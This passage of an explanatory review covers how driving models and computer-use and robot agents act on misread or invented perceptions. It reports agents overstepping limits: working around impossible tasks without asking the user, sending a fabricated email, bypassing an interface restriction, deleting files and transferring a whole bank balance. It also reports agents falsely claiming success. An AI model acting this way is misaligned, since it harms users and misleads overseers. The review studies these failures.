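Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. Nguyen and colleagues report metres and crashes, while Manalu and colleagues emphasise percentages of a very large response. A rough conversion brings them closer. If the 39 centimetres that the car loses in two seconds came from constant gentle braking, the loss would grow with the square of time. Over the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory, it would be:

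0.39 × (6.4 ÷ 2)² ≈ 4 metres

The KAIST study measured 1.6–2.1 metres at the end of the path, about half as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the KAIST edits included sideways decisions and the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Still, the difference is about what one would expect if the unfamiliar simulator had reduced the images' influence and increased the text's, though the text also had an effect on familiar data.

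The 20-metre shortfall also came from driving with the same false sentence at every step, whereas the KAIST researchers measured one plan at a time. When each plan starts from the result of the previous one, a modest change to a single plan can grow into a large change in position.

The text's effect may also depend on whether it describes speed or direction. Sentences about stopping or accelerating changed Alpamayo 1.5's speed in the expected direction, but whether its text said left or right hardly predicted where the car ended up. The images show the shape of the road, which leaves little choice about where to steer, but the right speed is often less obvious, so the text might influence it more. None of the experiments tests this directly. That would require editing speed and direction separately in the same familiar scenes and measuring each response along its own axis.

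The single green-light scene does not fit this pattern, since even an order to brake had no effect there. The replacement may have had a technical fault. The view of an open road may also have been clear enough to override the text, just as a stopped car filling the lane kept Alpamayo 1.5 from following the text about a clear road, but that cannot explain why nothing changed after the researchers hid the images.

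Alpamayo 1.5's text probably has a moderate effect on its speed, and a stronger one when the images are unclear or unfamiliar. False descriptions are also most likely in those conditions. A test on clear daytime roads could therefore show few false claims and little dependence on text, and miss the cases where both increase.

### What tighter coupling costs

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithful reasoning and robustness. When the car's actions depend closely on its text description of the scene, a person can learn something true from the text about why the car is braking, but a description of a nonexistent animal can also make it stop. If that dependence is loose, such an error does little harm, but the text doesn't indicate what the car will do, so a passenger who reads that the car has noticed a pedestrian would have no reason to expect it to slow down.

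The same choice affects what a safety monitor can do. In a tightly coupled model, a filter could prevent a wrong movement by catching a false sentence before it reaches the trajectory decoder. In ORION, correcting a false sentence would make the explanation more accurate but would not reliably make the driving safer.

ORION also shows that loose coupling does not guarantee robustness. The meaning of its text does not affect its trajectory, but repeating "depicts" 150 times in each answer shortened its three-second path by 3.7 metres. Its developers therefore get neither a useful explanation nor the full protection from strange text that they would have if the trajectory did not depend on the text at all.

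Developers can strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its trajectory through training. *Alpamayo-R1* describes trial-and-error training that rewards the model when its trajectory matches its reasoning, and reports a 37% improvement in that match. The released R1 model did not go through this stage, but Alpamayo 1.5 did. In the simulator, the sentence about an invented car moved R1's predicted position back by 7 centimetres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 39. On familiar data, negating the decision had about six times as much effect in Alpamayo 1.5 as in R1. The extra training is a likely reason, although Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer model also has a stronger language model and more training data.

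A model can earn a reward for consistency between its text and its driving even when the text is false, such as when it describes a nonexistent speed bump and brakes for it. NVIDIA also rewarded good reasoning and safe trajectories, which should discourage such errors in situations the training covers. An unfamiliar street may fall outside that training, and there the model may still act on its text even when the text is no longer reliable.

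Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward also harms causal reasoning, by tying the model's reasoning to explanations of typical driving and penalising correct reasoning about unusual cases. On their questions about what causes a car's behaviour, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason 2, a general model from the family that Alpamayo builds on, scored 70.6%. Two other driving models, whose training did not reward this kind of consistency, scored only 2 and 9 points below general models with the same or a closely related language model. The three driving models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess. Testing it would require training the same model with and without the reward.

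Limiting what the text can do may avoid part of the trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues suggest designs that let reasoning affect the trajectory but restrict its influence on safety-critical decisions. For example, a car could compute one plan with the text and another without it, then follow the slower one. A false report of a clear road could not make the car drive faster than the images alone would allow, but a true report of a hidden hazard could still slow it down. This would prevent a crash with the pedestrian at the curb only if the plan without text stopped for the pedestrian, which the experiment did not test. It would not help the car on the suburban street, because the imaginary speed bumps and animals produced the slower plan.

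## How computer-use agents turn a misread screen into a wrong click

A false sentence can shift a car's planned path by a few centimetres and make little difference to the drive, but a click either lands on the right button or it doesn't. If it lands on the wrong one, the software carries out that button's action. Engineers can often work out where a wrong click began, though, because they can save every screenshot along with the exact point the agent clicked.

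### One click, step by step

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, describe a task in LibreOffice Impress, a program for making slides. The user asks an agent to add the "dissolve" transition to the first slide. A successful click takes six steps:

1. Software takes a screenshot, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high.
2. The agent's model reads the state of the screen. Impress is open, the first slide is already selected, and the transition settings are out of sight.
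3. The model chooses an element to act on, in this case a small icon in the right-hand sidebar.
4. It writes the icon's coordinates, (1888, 438), meaning 1,888 pixels from the left edge and 438 from the top.
5. A program moves the pointer to that point and clicks.
6. The software takes a new screenshot, which should show the transition settings, and the cycle starts again.

The model writes the coordinates as ordinary text, and how strongly it favours one number over the others may indicate how reliable the click is. The program that moves the pointer doesn't have this information and clicks at whatever coordinates it receives. An icon 24 pixels wide and high would cover only about 0.03% of this screen, so even a small error could make the click miss.

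### Four errors that can end in the same click

An agent can misread the overall state of the screen. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent entering a PIN on a phone. The screen showed that three digits were already in, so the next digit was 7, but the agent concluded that it still had to enter the third digit, a 3.

A model can also report a screen element that isn't there. In another case from the same study, the agent had to return to the previous screen. Qwen2.5-VL reported a nonexistent back arrow in the bottom-left corner and tried to click it instead of using the phone's back command, which would have worked.

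An agent can choose the right element and still click the wrong place. In the slide task, one version of the agent correctly decided to click the transition icon but gave the coordinates (1614, 489), 274 pixels too far left. A person who read only the agent's stated intention would not notice the error.

Finally, the screen can change after the agent has read it. Suppose an agent means to click "Save for later", which is just below "Buy now" on a shopping page. While it works out where to click, a banner loads at the top and pushes "Buy now" down to where "Save for later" was. The agent clicks that spot and buys the item, even though it read its screenshot correctly.

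Jin and colleagues describe a case that looks similar but has a different cause. An agent started its task while the page was still loading. The screenshot showed a loading symbol, so the agent had misread the screen and should have waited. Tests that use saved screenshots can include that error, but they can't measure what happens when a screen changes after the agent reads it.

Misread screens are also a security problem, because people with bad intentions may take advantage of an agent's mistakes.

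### Eight types of failure

Jin and colleagues collected mistakes that three agents had made on recorded phone tasks and grouped them by similarity into four types of perception error and four types of reasoning error.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: screen state | The agent misreads the screen as a whole | It types before selecting the text field |
| Perception: existence | It invents an element | It selects a picture with no car in a puzzle that asks for cars |
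| Perception: attribute | It mistakes what an element looks like or does | It taps the icon beside a slider instead of moving the slider |
| Perception: relation | It mistakes where an element is, or how elements relate | It aims for a three-dot menu and clicks empty space |
| Reasoning: instruction | It ignores the instruction for this step | It opens the settings when told to click the first slide |
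| Reasoning: context | It contradicts its own reasoning, the history or the allowed actions | It types something other than the text it was given |
| Reasoning: logic | Its reasoning does not hold together | It goes back a screen to find meeting details, for no valid reason |
| Reasoning: fact | It lacks outside knowledge and makes something up | It takes Parinacota, a village in Chile, for Paris |

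Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. "Relation" includes clicks with the wrong coordinates, even if the agent understood the layout. "Attribute" includes overlooking an element that is present, because Jin and colleagues think the agent usually notices the element but mistakes it for something else. That may be right, but it is hard to tell from a misplaced click.

The formal definition concerns actions, not claims. An agent's information consists of the task, the current screenshot and the history so far. Its action counts as a hallucination if both of these conditions hold:

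P(chosen action | information) > P(best action | information)

value(best action) − value(chosen action) > δ

P is the probability the agent assigns to an action. The value of an action is the expected result if the agent then continues as well as its information allows, and δ is a small tolerance. Nobody can calculate these values for a real phone, so human experts judge what the agent should have done, seeing only what it saw.

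Under this definition, the accidental purchase would not be a hallucination, because the click was the best choice given the screenshot. A false statement that leads to a good action would not count either. In one case, an agent's reasoning gave the wrong coordinates but its final click landed on the right element, and Jin and colleagues counted the step as correct. Ignoring an instruction would count, even if the agent read the screen perfectly. The resulting rates therefore measure something closer to avoidable mistakes than to false perceptual claims.

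The researchers labelled a set of cases themselves, giving each up to three types because the types overlap, and then tested several VLMs as judges. A judge scored a point if the type it named was among the researchers' labels. In some cases the agent departed from the answer key but did something equally good. The researchers included these to catch judges that merely compared the action with the key.

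Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 81.4%, followed by Seed-1.8 at 68.8% and Qwen3-VL at 60.0%. On the simpler question of whether a case contained any hallucination, their accuracy was 89.8%, 78.7% and 76.0%. These scores may be somewhat generous, because when several judges kept disagreeing with a label, the researchers reviewed the case and added the judges' answer if all the researchers found it reasonable. The labels may also be uneven, since Seed-1.8 was correct on 84% of one annotator's cases but only 62% of another's.

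The most common error depended on the agent. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, most often made perception errors of the "relation" type. UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate software, made fewer perception errors but more reasoning errors, especially ignoring the instruction for the current step. Logical and factual errors were rare.

### Training agents to describe the screen first

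Jin and colleagues' remedy makes the agent first describe the screen, then relate the description to the task and its history, decide what to do, and write the action. The agent then checks the action against its reasoning and summarises the step for later use. The researchers taught agents this routine with 3,000 worked examples, then trained them by trial and error on 6,000 more.

The table shows the effect on a set of error-prone requests, measured as the percentage of responses that Gemini 3 Flash judged to contain a hallucination.

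| Agent | Before | Examples without the routine | Plus trial and error | Full method with the routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 25.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 34.0% | 30.9% | 21.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 21.7% |

The full method cut the rate by roughly half or more. Ordinary extra training produced most of that gain, and the routine itself accounts for the last 8–11 percentage points. Some of the remaining gain may be due to familiarity, because many training examples came from the same collections of phone tasks that the researchers used for testing. If the researchers chose the error-prone requests because the original agents had failed on them, the comparison would also favour any new version, even one that made just as many mistakes on other requests.

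The size of the gain also depends on the judge. For GUI-Owl, the measured fall was 33 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and 16 and 19 points with the other two judges.

The agents also got better at finding elements on the large, crowded screens of professional software. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.3%, and UI-TARS's from 43.8% to 48.8%. After the extra training, all three agents still missed the target more than half the time.

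An agent that describes the screen before clicking may notice that there is no back arrow. But a false description can also affect the click, as Alpamayo 1.5's imaginary speed bumps affected its driving. The overall rates suggest that describing the screen first helps more than it harms, but they do not measure how strongly the click depends on the description.

### Similar icons and missing icons

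A single-step test can distinguish choosing the wrong element from inventing one. Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, built GUI-HalluBench, a set of 2,000 screens from phones, websites and desktop programs, half in English and half in Chinese. About 40% of the questions ask for an icon that has a lookalike on the same screen, such as "Tennis" beside "Table Tennis". The rest ask for something that isn't on the screen, such as 17 November on a calendar that doesn't show that date.

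The table gives results for the English screens. A higher score is better in both columns.

| Model | Located the right icon despite a lookalike | Declined when the icon was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% |
| UGround-7B | 55.7% | 38.0% |

The proprietary models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. A more durable finding is that some models trained specifically to find screen elements, such as UI-TARS and UGround, declined to give a location much less often than general-purpose models. This is probably because they were trained mostly on requests for things that were on the screen, so they learned to always give a location.

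The prompt probably made the problem worse by requiring that every model's output "must be only" a set of coordinates. This left no approved way to report a missing icon, much like the strict format in OpenAI's missing-chart test. A model that gives coordinates for a missing icon may have imagined the icon or may simply have followed the instructions. Either way, a program that receives the coordinates will click on them.

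The lookalike score is also ambiguous, because a model can fail either by picking the wrong icon or by picking the right one and drawing the box in the wrong place. Misplaced boxes must have been a serious problem for GPT-4o. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to list everything on the English screens, only 4.3% of its boxes matched a real element.

The paper concludes that models hallucinate because they are poor at this kind of listing, which it calls parsing. Models that parsed better tended to hallucinate less. But GPT-4o was among the best at declining when an icon was absent, despite being one of the worst at parsing. This suggests that a model can often tell that an icon is missing without being able to locate the icons that are present.

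Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Asking models to list the elements before choosing one raised the average score by only 1.5–2.6 percentage points. The gain may have been small because the prompt still required models to output only the final coordinates, which left them no room to write the list. Further training raised Qwen3-VL's average from 66.0% to 73.0%. The training data included both 10,000 screens with lookalikes or missing icons and many examples of parsing, so it is unclear which part helped.

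### The commonest error depends on the software

Whole tasks add errors that a single-step test leaves out. Choi and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, based on GPT-5.4-mini, on three benchmarks. A language model read the record of each failure and assigned one or more of four labels:

- A *cognitive failure* is a wrong goal, plan or conclusion, such as treating a failed action as a success.
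- A *visual state misunderstanding* is a misreading of the visible screen, such as believing that a closed menu is open.
- *Hidden operation blindness* is failure to find a command that the screen does not show, such as one inside a menu.
- A *grounding error* is a click that misses the element the agent intended to click.

Choi and colleagues report that the most common error differed between benchmarks. On WebForge, which tests agents on websites, grounding errors were the most common, occurring in 70.0% of tasks. Websites have many small links close together, so a click with slightly wrong coordinates can miss its target. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screenshots, the most common error was visual misunderstanding, at 45.1%.

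For OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the paper singles out hidden operations. Their rate was 67.1%, compared with only 8.0% on WebForge, and desktop programs keep many commands in menus. But cognitive failures (82.6%) and visual misunderstandings (73.1%) were more common on OSWorld. The agent completed only 18.3% of the tasks, so if these percentages are shares of all tasks, as the labelling instructions specify, nearly every failed task received the label "cognitive failure", which makes the label little help in explaining any of the failures.

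The figures for different benchmarks are also not directly comparable, because an OSWorld task can last 50 steps and gets the label if it contains even one misreading, whereas AgentNetBench counts each action separately. If a desktop task took 15 steps and errors were independent, a misreading in 73.1% of tasks would correspond to a misreading rate of about 8% per step, far below the 45.1% on AgentNetBench.

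The researchers then gave the agent example screenshots from earlier tasks, each paired with the correct action. On OSWorld, this reduced some errors and increased others.

| Examples supplied | Visual misunderstanding | Hidden operation | Grounding error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% | 18.3% |
| Full screenshots | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% | 20.4% |
| Cropped screenshots | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% | 25.8% |
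| Cropped and better matched, with help after errors | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 27.2% |

Full screenshots slightly reduced misreadings but increased missed clicks, perhaps because the extra images contained so much irrelevant detail. Cropping each example to the part of the screen that mattered worked better. The full system, in the last row, also matched examples to the current step and supplied recovery examples when a separate check detected an error.

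That last change more than halved the share of tasks with a misreading, from 68.3% to 32.3%, yet the agent completed only about four more of the 316 tasks. Most of the tasks in which it now read the screen correctly must have failed for some other reason. The misreading labels may also be unreliable, because a language model assigned them from the records.

### When an item is missing and the agent makes a substitute

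An agent can also do the wrong thing after reading the screen correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests in which the company altered computer environments to make the requested task impossible, then checked whether the model worked around the problem without asking the user. Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier Claude models, and it still did so when its instructions discouraged it.

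The card gives three examples, and they differ in what the model must have noticed:

- The task was to label an issue in a software repository that did not exist. The model created the repository, and then an issue to label. It would have had little reason to do so unless it had noticed that the repository was missing.
- A web page was broken, and the model used programming commands to get around it, although its instructions allowed only the graphical interface. Here too it had apparently recognised the problem.
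- The task was to forward an email that was not in the inbox. The model sometimes wrote an email itself, "based on hallucinated information", and sent it.

Only the email might involve confabulated perception. The model may have believed it had seen the message, as other models described X-rays that nobody had supplied. Or it may have known the message was missing and made up a replacement. Writing a new email instead of pressing "Forward" suggests the second explanation, but Anthropic does not say which is correct. The model's reasoning just before it wrote the email could help settle this.

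The recipient gets a false email either way, but the remedies differ. Better vision might help if the model misread the screen as showing the message, but a model that detected the message was missing needs training or instructions to stop and tell the user.

Anthropic also reviewed the model's behaviour during training and found a few clearer cases of confabulation, especially when a simulated user seemed to expect the model to have seen an input that was missing. Those observations come from unfinished versions of the model, and the February 2026 card may not describe how later Claude models behave.

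### Reading the screen correctly and carrying on

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pursue a goal when they should stop. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks. Some requests seem harmless until the agent opens a file and sees its contents, some leave out important details, and some are contradictory or impossible. A language model judged each attempt, and its verdicts matched human ones in 93.75% of a sample of 48.

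Across nine models, the agents showed an intention to press on in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

Many of the failures did not start with a misread screen. In one task, the agent had to copy the text of a file, a violent threat, into a comment on someone's post. GPT-4.1 quoted the threat accurately in its reasoning, then worked out where to click to copy it. In another task, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files with a setting that would open them to everyone. o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and named a safer one, then typed the command for the insecure one.

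DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, had the highest rate, 95.5%. It worked from the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen, so it could not have misread a screenshot, though it could still have misunderstood the text. The other eight models received the same text along with screenshots, and the text should have made them less likely to make visual mistakes.

Shayegani and colleagues also told the agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, but the average for all nine models fell only to 61.4%. Since the instruction did not change Opus 4's vision, many of its original failures were probably errors of judgement. Some may have been careless readings that it corrected when it took more time.

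A few tasks fall between misreading the screen and pressing on regardless. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder, and the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name, without opening it, and it deleted all the files. Opening the scripts would have revealed the danger. The agents had read the names correctly but acted as if they had also seen the contents, much as the household robot called a floor dry without having looked at it.

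In other tasks, the agent could not have found the missing information by looking. One user asked the agent to repay a friend but did not say how much. GPT-4.1 transferred the user's entire checking account balance of $2,350. Only the user knew the right amount, so the agent needed to ask.

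## How errors persist over many steps, and how many failures begin in perception

A misread screen or scene can affect an agent long after the image is gone. At each step, the agent adds to a record of what it has seen and done, and its later steps depend on that record as well as on the newest image.

### How a false claim outlives its image

Suppose a user asks an agent to enter the totals of twenty invoices in a spreadsheet and then pay them. On invoice 4, the agent reads 1,830 as 1,380. At every step it works from three inputs:

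action = model(task, history, current screenshot)

The history is a running record of what the agent wrote and did. Once the agent writes "Invoice 4: 1,380", the wrong total is in the history alongside the correct ones, and nothing marks it as doubtful. Screenshots take up much more space than text, so an engineer may have the agent keep only the latest few. The wrong total then stays in the history after the screenshot of the invoice is gone, and the agent can check it only by opening the invoice again.

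The error also changes what the agent sees next. After it types 1,380 into the spreadsheet, every later screenshot of the spreadsheet shows 1,380. If the agent looks at the sheet before paying, it reads the screen correctly, finds the number it expects and pays the wrong amount.

A fresh observation therefore helps only if it shows something that the error did not produce, such as the original invoice. A robot that misses a bowl gets such evidence automatically in its next camera frame. The model must also give the new image more weight than its history, and do so in time, because rereading invoice 4 is of little use after the bank has sent the payment.

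Deleting the history would be a poor remedy, because agents need it. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) removed the list of earlier actions from questions about phone tasks. The accuracy of five models fell by an average of 9.5% on one set of questions and 10% on another. The histories came from existing recordings of phone use and were presumably accurate, so the test doesn't measure how much a false history would reduce accuracy.

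### Acting on a step that never happened

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the *Mirage* study of missing images, covers agents that act on a false account of what has happened. It counts an action as a hallucination if it conflicts with the task instructions, the history or the current observation. Examples include repeating a finished step, which conflicts with the history, and clicking a nonexistent button, which conflicts with the current observation.

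In one case, an agent in a simulated company had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to open a chat with Mark Johnson, which took a click and then a separate command to type the name. The agent combined the two steps into one invalid command, so the chat with Mike stayed open. Acting as if it had reached Mark, the agent sent Mike the password message meant for Mark.

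The agent had a fresh observation showing the wrong chat, but its history contained a command to open the right one, and it apparently assumed the command had worked. Comparing the name on the chat with the intended recipient would have prevented the leak.

Such moments are hard to study because an agent may take a different path on each attempt at a task. Zhang and colleagues therefore freeze the task, history and observation just before a likely mistake and ask each model only for its next action. A second language model judges whether that action fits the evidence. The researchers identified six situations in existing benchmarks that tend to cause mistakes. One is a screen that did not change as expected. Another is a history of failed or repeated actions, after which a faithful agent would try something else.

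Testing every model at the same frozen moment gives them all the same evidence, but it does not show whether an agent would notice its mistake one step later. This limitation matters a great deal for a click the agent could repeat, but little for the password message, which it could not take back. Zhang and colleagues report that hallucinations persisted even in the strongest agents of the time, which are now old.

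More recent agents seem to notice failure more often, at least when they control robots. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that write code to move simulated robot arms. The agents ended 1,088 of the failed runs themselves. They gave up in an estimated 80% of these and wrongly claimed success in only 0.8%. Some of the agents could read the simulator's exact state, which makes a false claim of success less likely.

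Noticing a failure did not always lead to a correction. Among sampled failed runs in which the agents had only cameras and the robot's own sensors, 53% ended on a step that the agent had failed at least three times and that had taken up at least a third of the run. New images were available after each attempt, but images alone do not correct a weak grip or a bad plan.

### How small error rates add up

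The number of steps in a task has grown quickly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of desktop work, takes agents more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for running long agent tasks, OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Most of the tasks require information from at least two programs or services, so a number the agent misreads in one can easily end up in another.

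If the chance of an uncorrected misreading is p at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, then:

P(at least one uncorrected misreading) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an invented misreading rate of 0.5% per step. In the last column, a check catches 80% of the misreadings, leaving 0.1% per step. The 318-step task is only an illustration.

| Steps in the task | Tasks affected at 0.5% per step | Tasks affected if a check catches 80% |
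|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 3% |
| 250 | 71% | 22% |
| 318 | 80% | 27% |

In a 318-step task, a check that catches 80% of misreadings cuts the share of affected tasks by only about two-thirds. A task contains 1.6 misreadings on average, so the check must often catch two or three to leave the task unaffected. It would have to catch about 97% of misreadings to bring the share of affected tasks down to 5%.

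The independence assumption matters a lot. An agent that struggles with one typeface will misread it again on the next page. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.5%, but misreadings come in runs of ten steps. A new run would start at about 0.05% of steps, and about 15% of 318-step tasks would contain any misreading, instead of 80%. The affected tasks would each contain more errors. The check may not be independent either, because a model that reads the same blurred number twice can make the same mistake both times.

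A single misreading can make a whole task fail, though not every misreading affects the result. Under the stricter of the two scores in *LongHorizon-Harness*, a task succeeds only if it earns full marks, so one wrong invoice total could cause a failure even after hours of correct work.

An agent can often succeed at long tasks only if fatal misreadings are rare. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use a robot arm and three cameras to carry out science experiments in a simulated laboratory, such as measuring the stiffness of a spring. GPT-6 Astra made an average of 977 tool calls per run and succeeded on 35.7% of the tasks. If each call carried an independent 0.5% chance of a fatal misreading, fewer than 1% of runs of that length would succeed. Under the same assumption of independence, the observed success rate is possible only if the chance was below roughly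 0.1% per call. Many calls only moved the arm, so the rate per instrument reading could have been higher.

### Why estimates range from 5% to 78%

Researchers who ask how many failures begin in perception get very different answers.

Gupta and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions based on real agent tasks, such as choosing the right place to click from four options. In a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers, 78% of those on questions about websites and apps were *grounding errors*, in which the model understood the goal but picked the wrong element or location. Gupta and colleagues categorised invented elements separately, so the 78% is not a rate of confabulated perception.

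In the simulated laboratory, Gao and colleagues attributed 8–23% of each agent's failed runs to errors in observing, such as misreading a digit or scale. Errors in acting, such as dropping a part or knocking it over, accounted for 62–80%.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on 90 physical puzzles with little room for error, such as guiding a part through a gap barely wider than itself. When the agents had to rely on cameras and the robot's own sensors, perception accounted for 5% of failed attempts, planning for 25% and execution for 38%. In one perception error, an agent mistook a post for the ring around it, and the gripper closed on air.

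| Study | What the percentage counts | Share linked to perception |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Wrong answers about websites and apps | 78% |
| Gao and colleagues | Failed runs | 8–23%, depending on the agent |
| Wang and colleagues, from transcripts | Failed attempts, including those in runs that later succeeded | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, from replays | Failed runs | 10% |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. Half of the questions behind the 78% come from two datasets that ask only where to click, so grounding is nearly the only thing that can go wrong, and the wrong options could be just a few pixels from the right one. If every analysed error in those two datasets was a grounding error, grounding would account for about 56% of the errors in the other half, where the model had to choose the next action. Multiple-choice questions also exclude physical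 failures, such as dropping an object or knocking it over. A robot in a laboratory can fail in such ways many times before it reaches an instrument it has to read.

Whether a failure is classed as a perception failure also depends on which errors a study counts. In the password case, the first error was an invalid command and the second was a false belief about which chat was open. A study that labels only the first error would not count this as a perception failure, but one that labels every error would. Gao and colleagues count the earliest error that the agent does not correct and after which it can no longer succeed. By that rule, the invalid command would not count, because the agent could have tried again, but the false belief would count once it led the agent to send the message.

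When a study allows several labels per failure, as Choi and colleagues' study of desktop tasks did, the percentages for different kinds of error overlap. None of these percentages shows how many tasks would have succeeded without that kind of error.

Who assigns the labels, and from what evidence, also matters. In the multiple-choice study, Gemini labelled its own wrong answers. It received the correct answer and its written reasoning, and chose the best-fitting cause from the researchers' list. The researchers checked 100 labels by hand and found them accurate. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, as the experiments on driving models showed, and in that case neither Gemini nor a human checker can find the real cause by reading it.

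Wang and colleagues labelled failures in the robot puzzles in two ways, which allows a direct test of the labelling. They based one set of labels on transcripts of the agents' work and the other on replays of the robot's movements in the simulator, where the true position of every object is known. Both methods ranked execution first, planning second and perception third. But they gave the same cause for the same step of the same run in only 135 of 293 cases (46%).

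Both sets of labels also define perception errors narrowly. The transcript labels describe what happened in the attempt, so if an agent misjudges a part's shape, the failure may count as a planning error when the part collides with something, or as an execution error when the grip slips. If the agent tries again without saying what went wrong, the cause is labelled "unclear". In the replay labels, a failure counts as a perception error only when the agent reports a position more than one centimetre from the true one. The share of failures that began with a wrong estimate of the scene could therefore be well above 5% or 10%.

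### Supplying the missing information

A more direct test is to give the agent correct information and see whether it succeeds. Wang and colleagues did this on 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved with full access to the simulator but failed when relying on its sensors.

| Information added to the sensor data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Objects' positions and orientations | 28.9% |
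| Parts' shapes and where to grip them | 37.8% |
| Both | 60.0% |

Together, the two kinds of information produced about twice the sum of their separate gains, though the size of the extra gain is uncertain with only 15 puzzles. To get a ring off a post, the robot has to know both where the ring is and how much room it has to move. In a typical run, the agents could already locate parts well, with a best position estimate 1.5 millimetres off, but their best estimate of a part's extent was off by 13.9 millimetres on its worst side.

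So spatial information mattered far more on these puzzles than the 5% label suggests. But the researchers chose puzzles where the extra access had made a difference, so the gain would probably be smaller across all 90. The gain also does not show that the agent had confabulated, because a camera may not capture the back of a part, and the agent then has to estimate its shape from incomplete evidence.

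Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on five of their laboratory tasks. They took over different parts of the work and left the rest to the agent.

| What the researchers supplied | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The experimental method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Every physical operation | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| The method and every operation | 80% | 70% | 40% |
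| The instrument readings, as text | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The last row covers 27 tasks instead of five, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The per-task scores in the other rows are all 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests only two runs of each task. Small differences between those rows may be due to chance, but the jump after the researchers took over the physical work is too large to be explained that way.

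Once the agents no longer had to do the physical work, reading errors made up a larger share of their failures. All of DeepSeek's remaining failures in the third row were on a lens focal-length task, where the DeepSeek and Kimi agents took readings from a blurred image or misread a position on a scale. Across the full benchmark, observing errors had accounted for at most 23% of any agent's failures. DeepSeek's runs had previously ended before a misreading could decide the result, so the increase does not mean its vision had become worse. Similarly, once the household planner could not write an invalid step, most of its remaining failures came from its scene description.

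A single wrong digit can make a laboratory run fail, because the agent may submit only one final answer. In one run, an agent misread an ammeter by a factor of ten. But few failures were near misses, since making the permitted error ten times larger raised average success only from 19.3% to 20.7%. Most of the submitted numbers were already accurate, and when a run failed despite an accurate number, the agent had broken another rule, such as by leaving a part out of place.

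### When the claim is false but the action succeeds

*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted successes as well as failures, so it can show how often an agent makes a false claim and succeeds anyway, which a study of failures alone cannot. The study gave seven fairly small VLMs images of a route with an obstacle on it, such as a traffic cone or an overhanging branch. It recorded whether each model named the obstacle correctly, and whether the path it planned reached the goal without coming within 30 centimetres of the obstacle. The table shows the results for Idefics3-8B.

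| | Path succeeded | Path failed |
|---|---|---|
| Named the obstacle correctly | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Misnamed the obstacle | 40.4% | 34.2% |

Idefics3 misnamed the obstacle but still succeeded on 40.4% of routes, its most common outcome. Its path succeeded 59% of the time when the name was right (14.9 ÷ 25.3) and 54% of the time when the name was wrong (40.4 ÷ 74.6). For the other six models, success rates with a correct name were between 4 points lower and 7 points higher than with a wrong one. Knowing whether a model had named the obstacle correctly would therefore have helped little in predicting whether its path was safe.

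One reason is that the models did not need to recognise the obstacle, because their instructions already gave its position and the side on which to pass it. A model that called a traffic cone a barrel could still steer around the right spot. The false name also appears to come from a separate task, writing directions for a pedestrian, so it may never have been in the model's input when it planned the path.

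Many of the obstacles were also not in the drone's way. The success rates in this analysis match those for a drone flying at a fixed height, and the obstacle was out of the way on 71% of that drone's routes. Idefics3 succeeded on 65% of those routes, but its overall success rate implies a rate of only about 31% on routes where the drone had to go around the obstacle or stop. At least three-quarters of the cases in which it misnamed the obstacle but still succeeded must therefore have been on routes where the obstacle was out of the way.

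The scoring of names may also have been strict. In this analysis, no model named the obstacle correctly on more than about 45% of routes, but Hu and colleagues report elsewhere that the models' descriptions matched the obstacle's type in 61–75% of cases.

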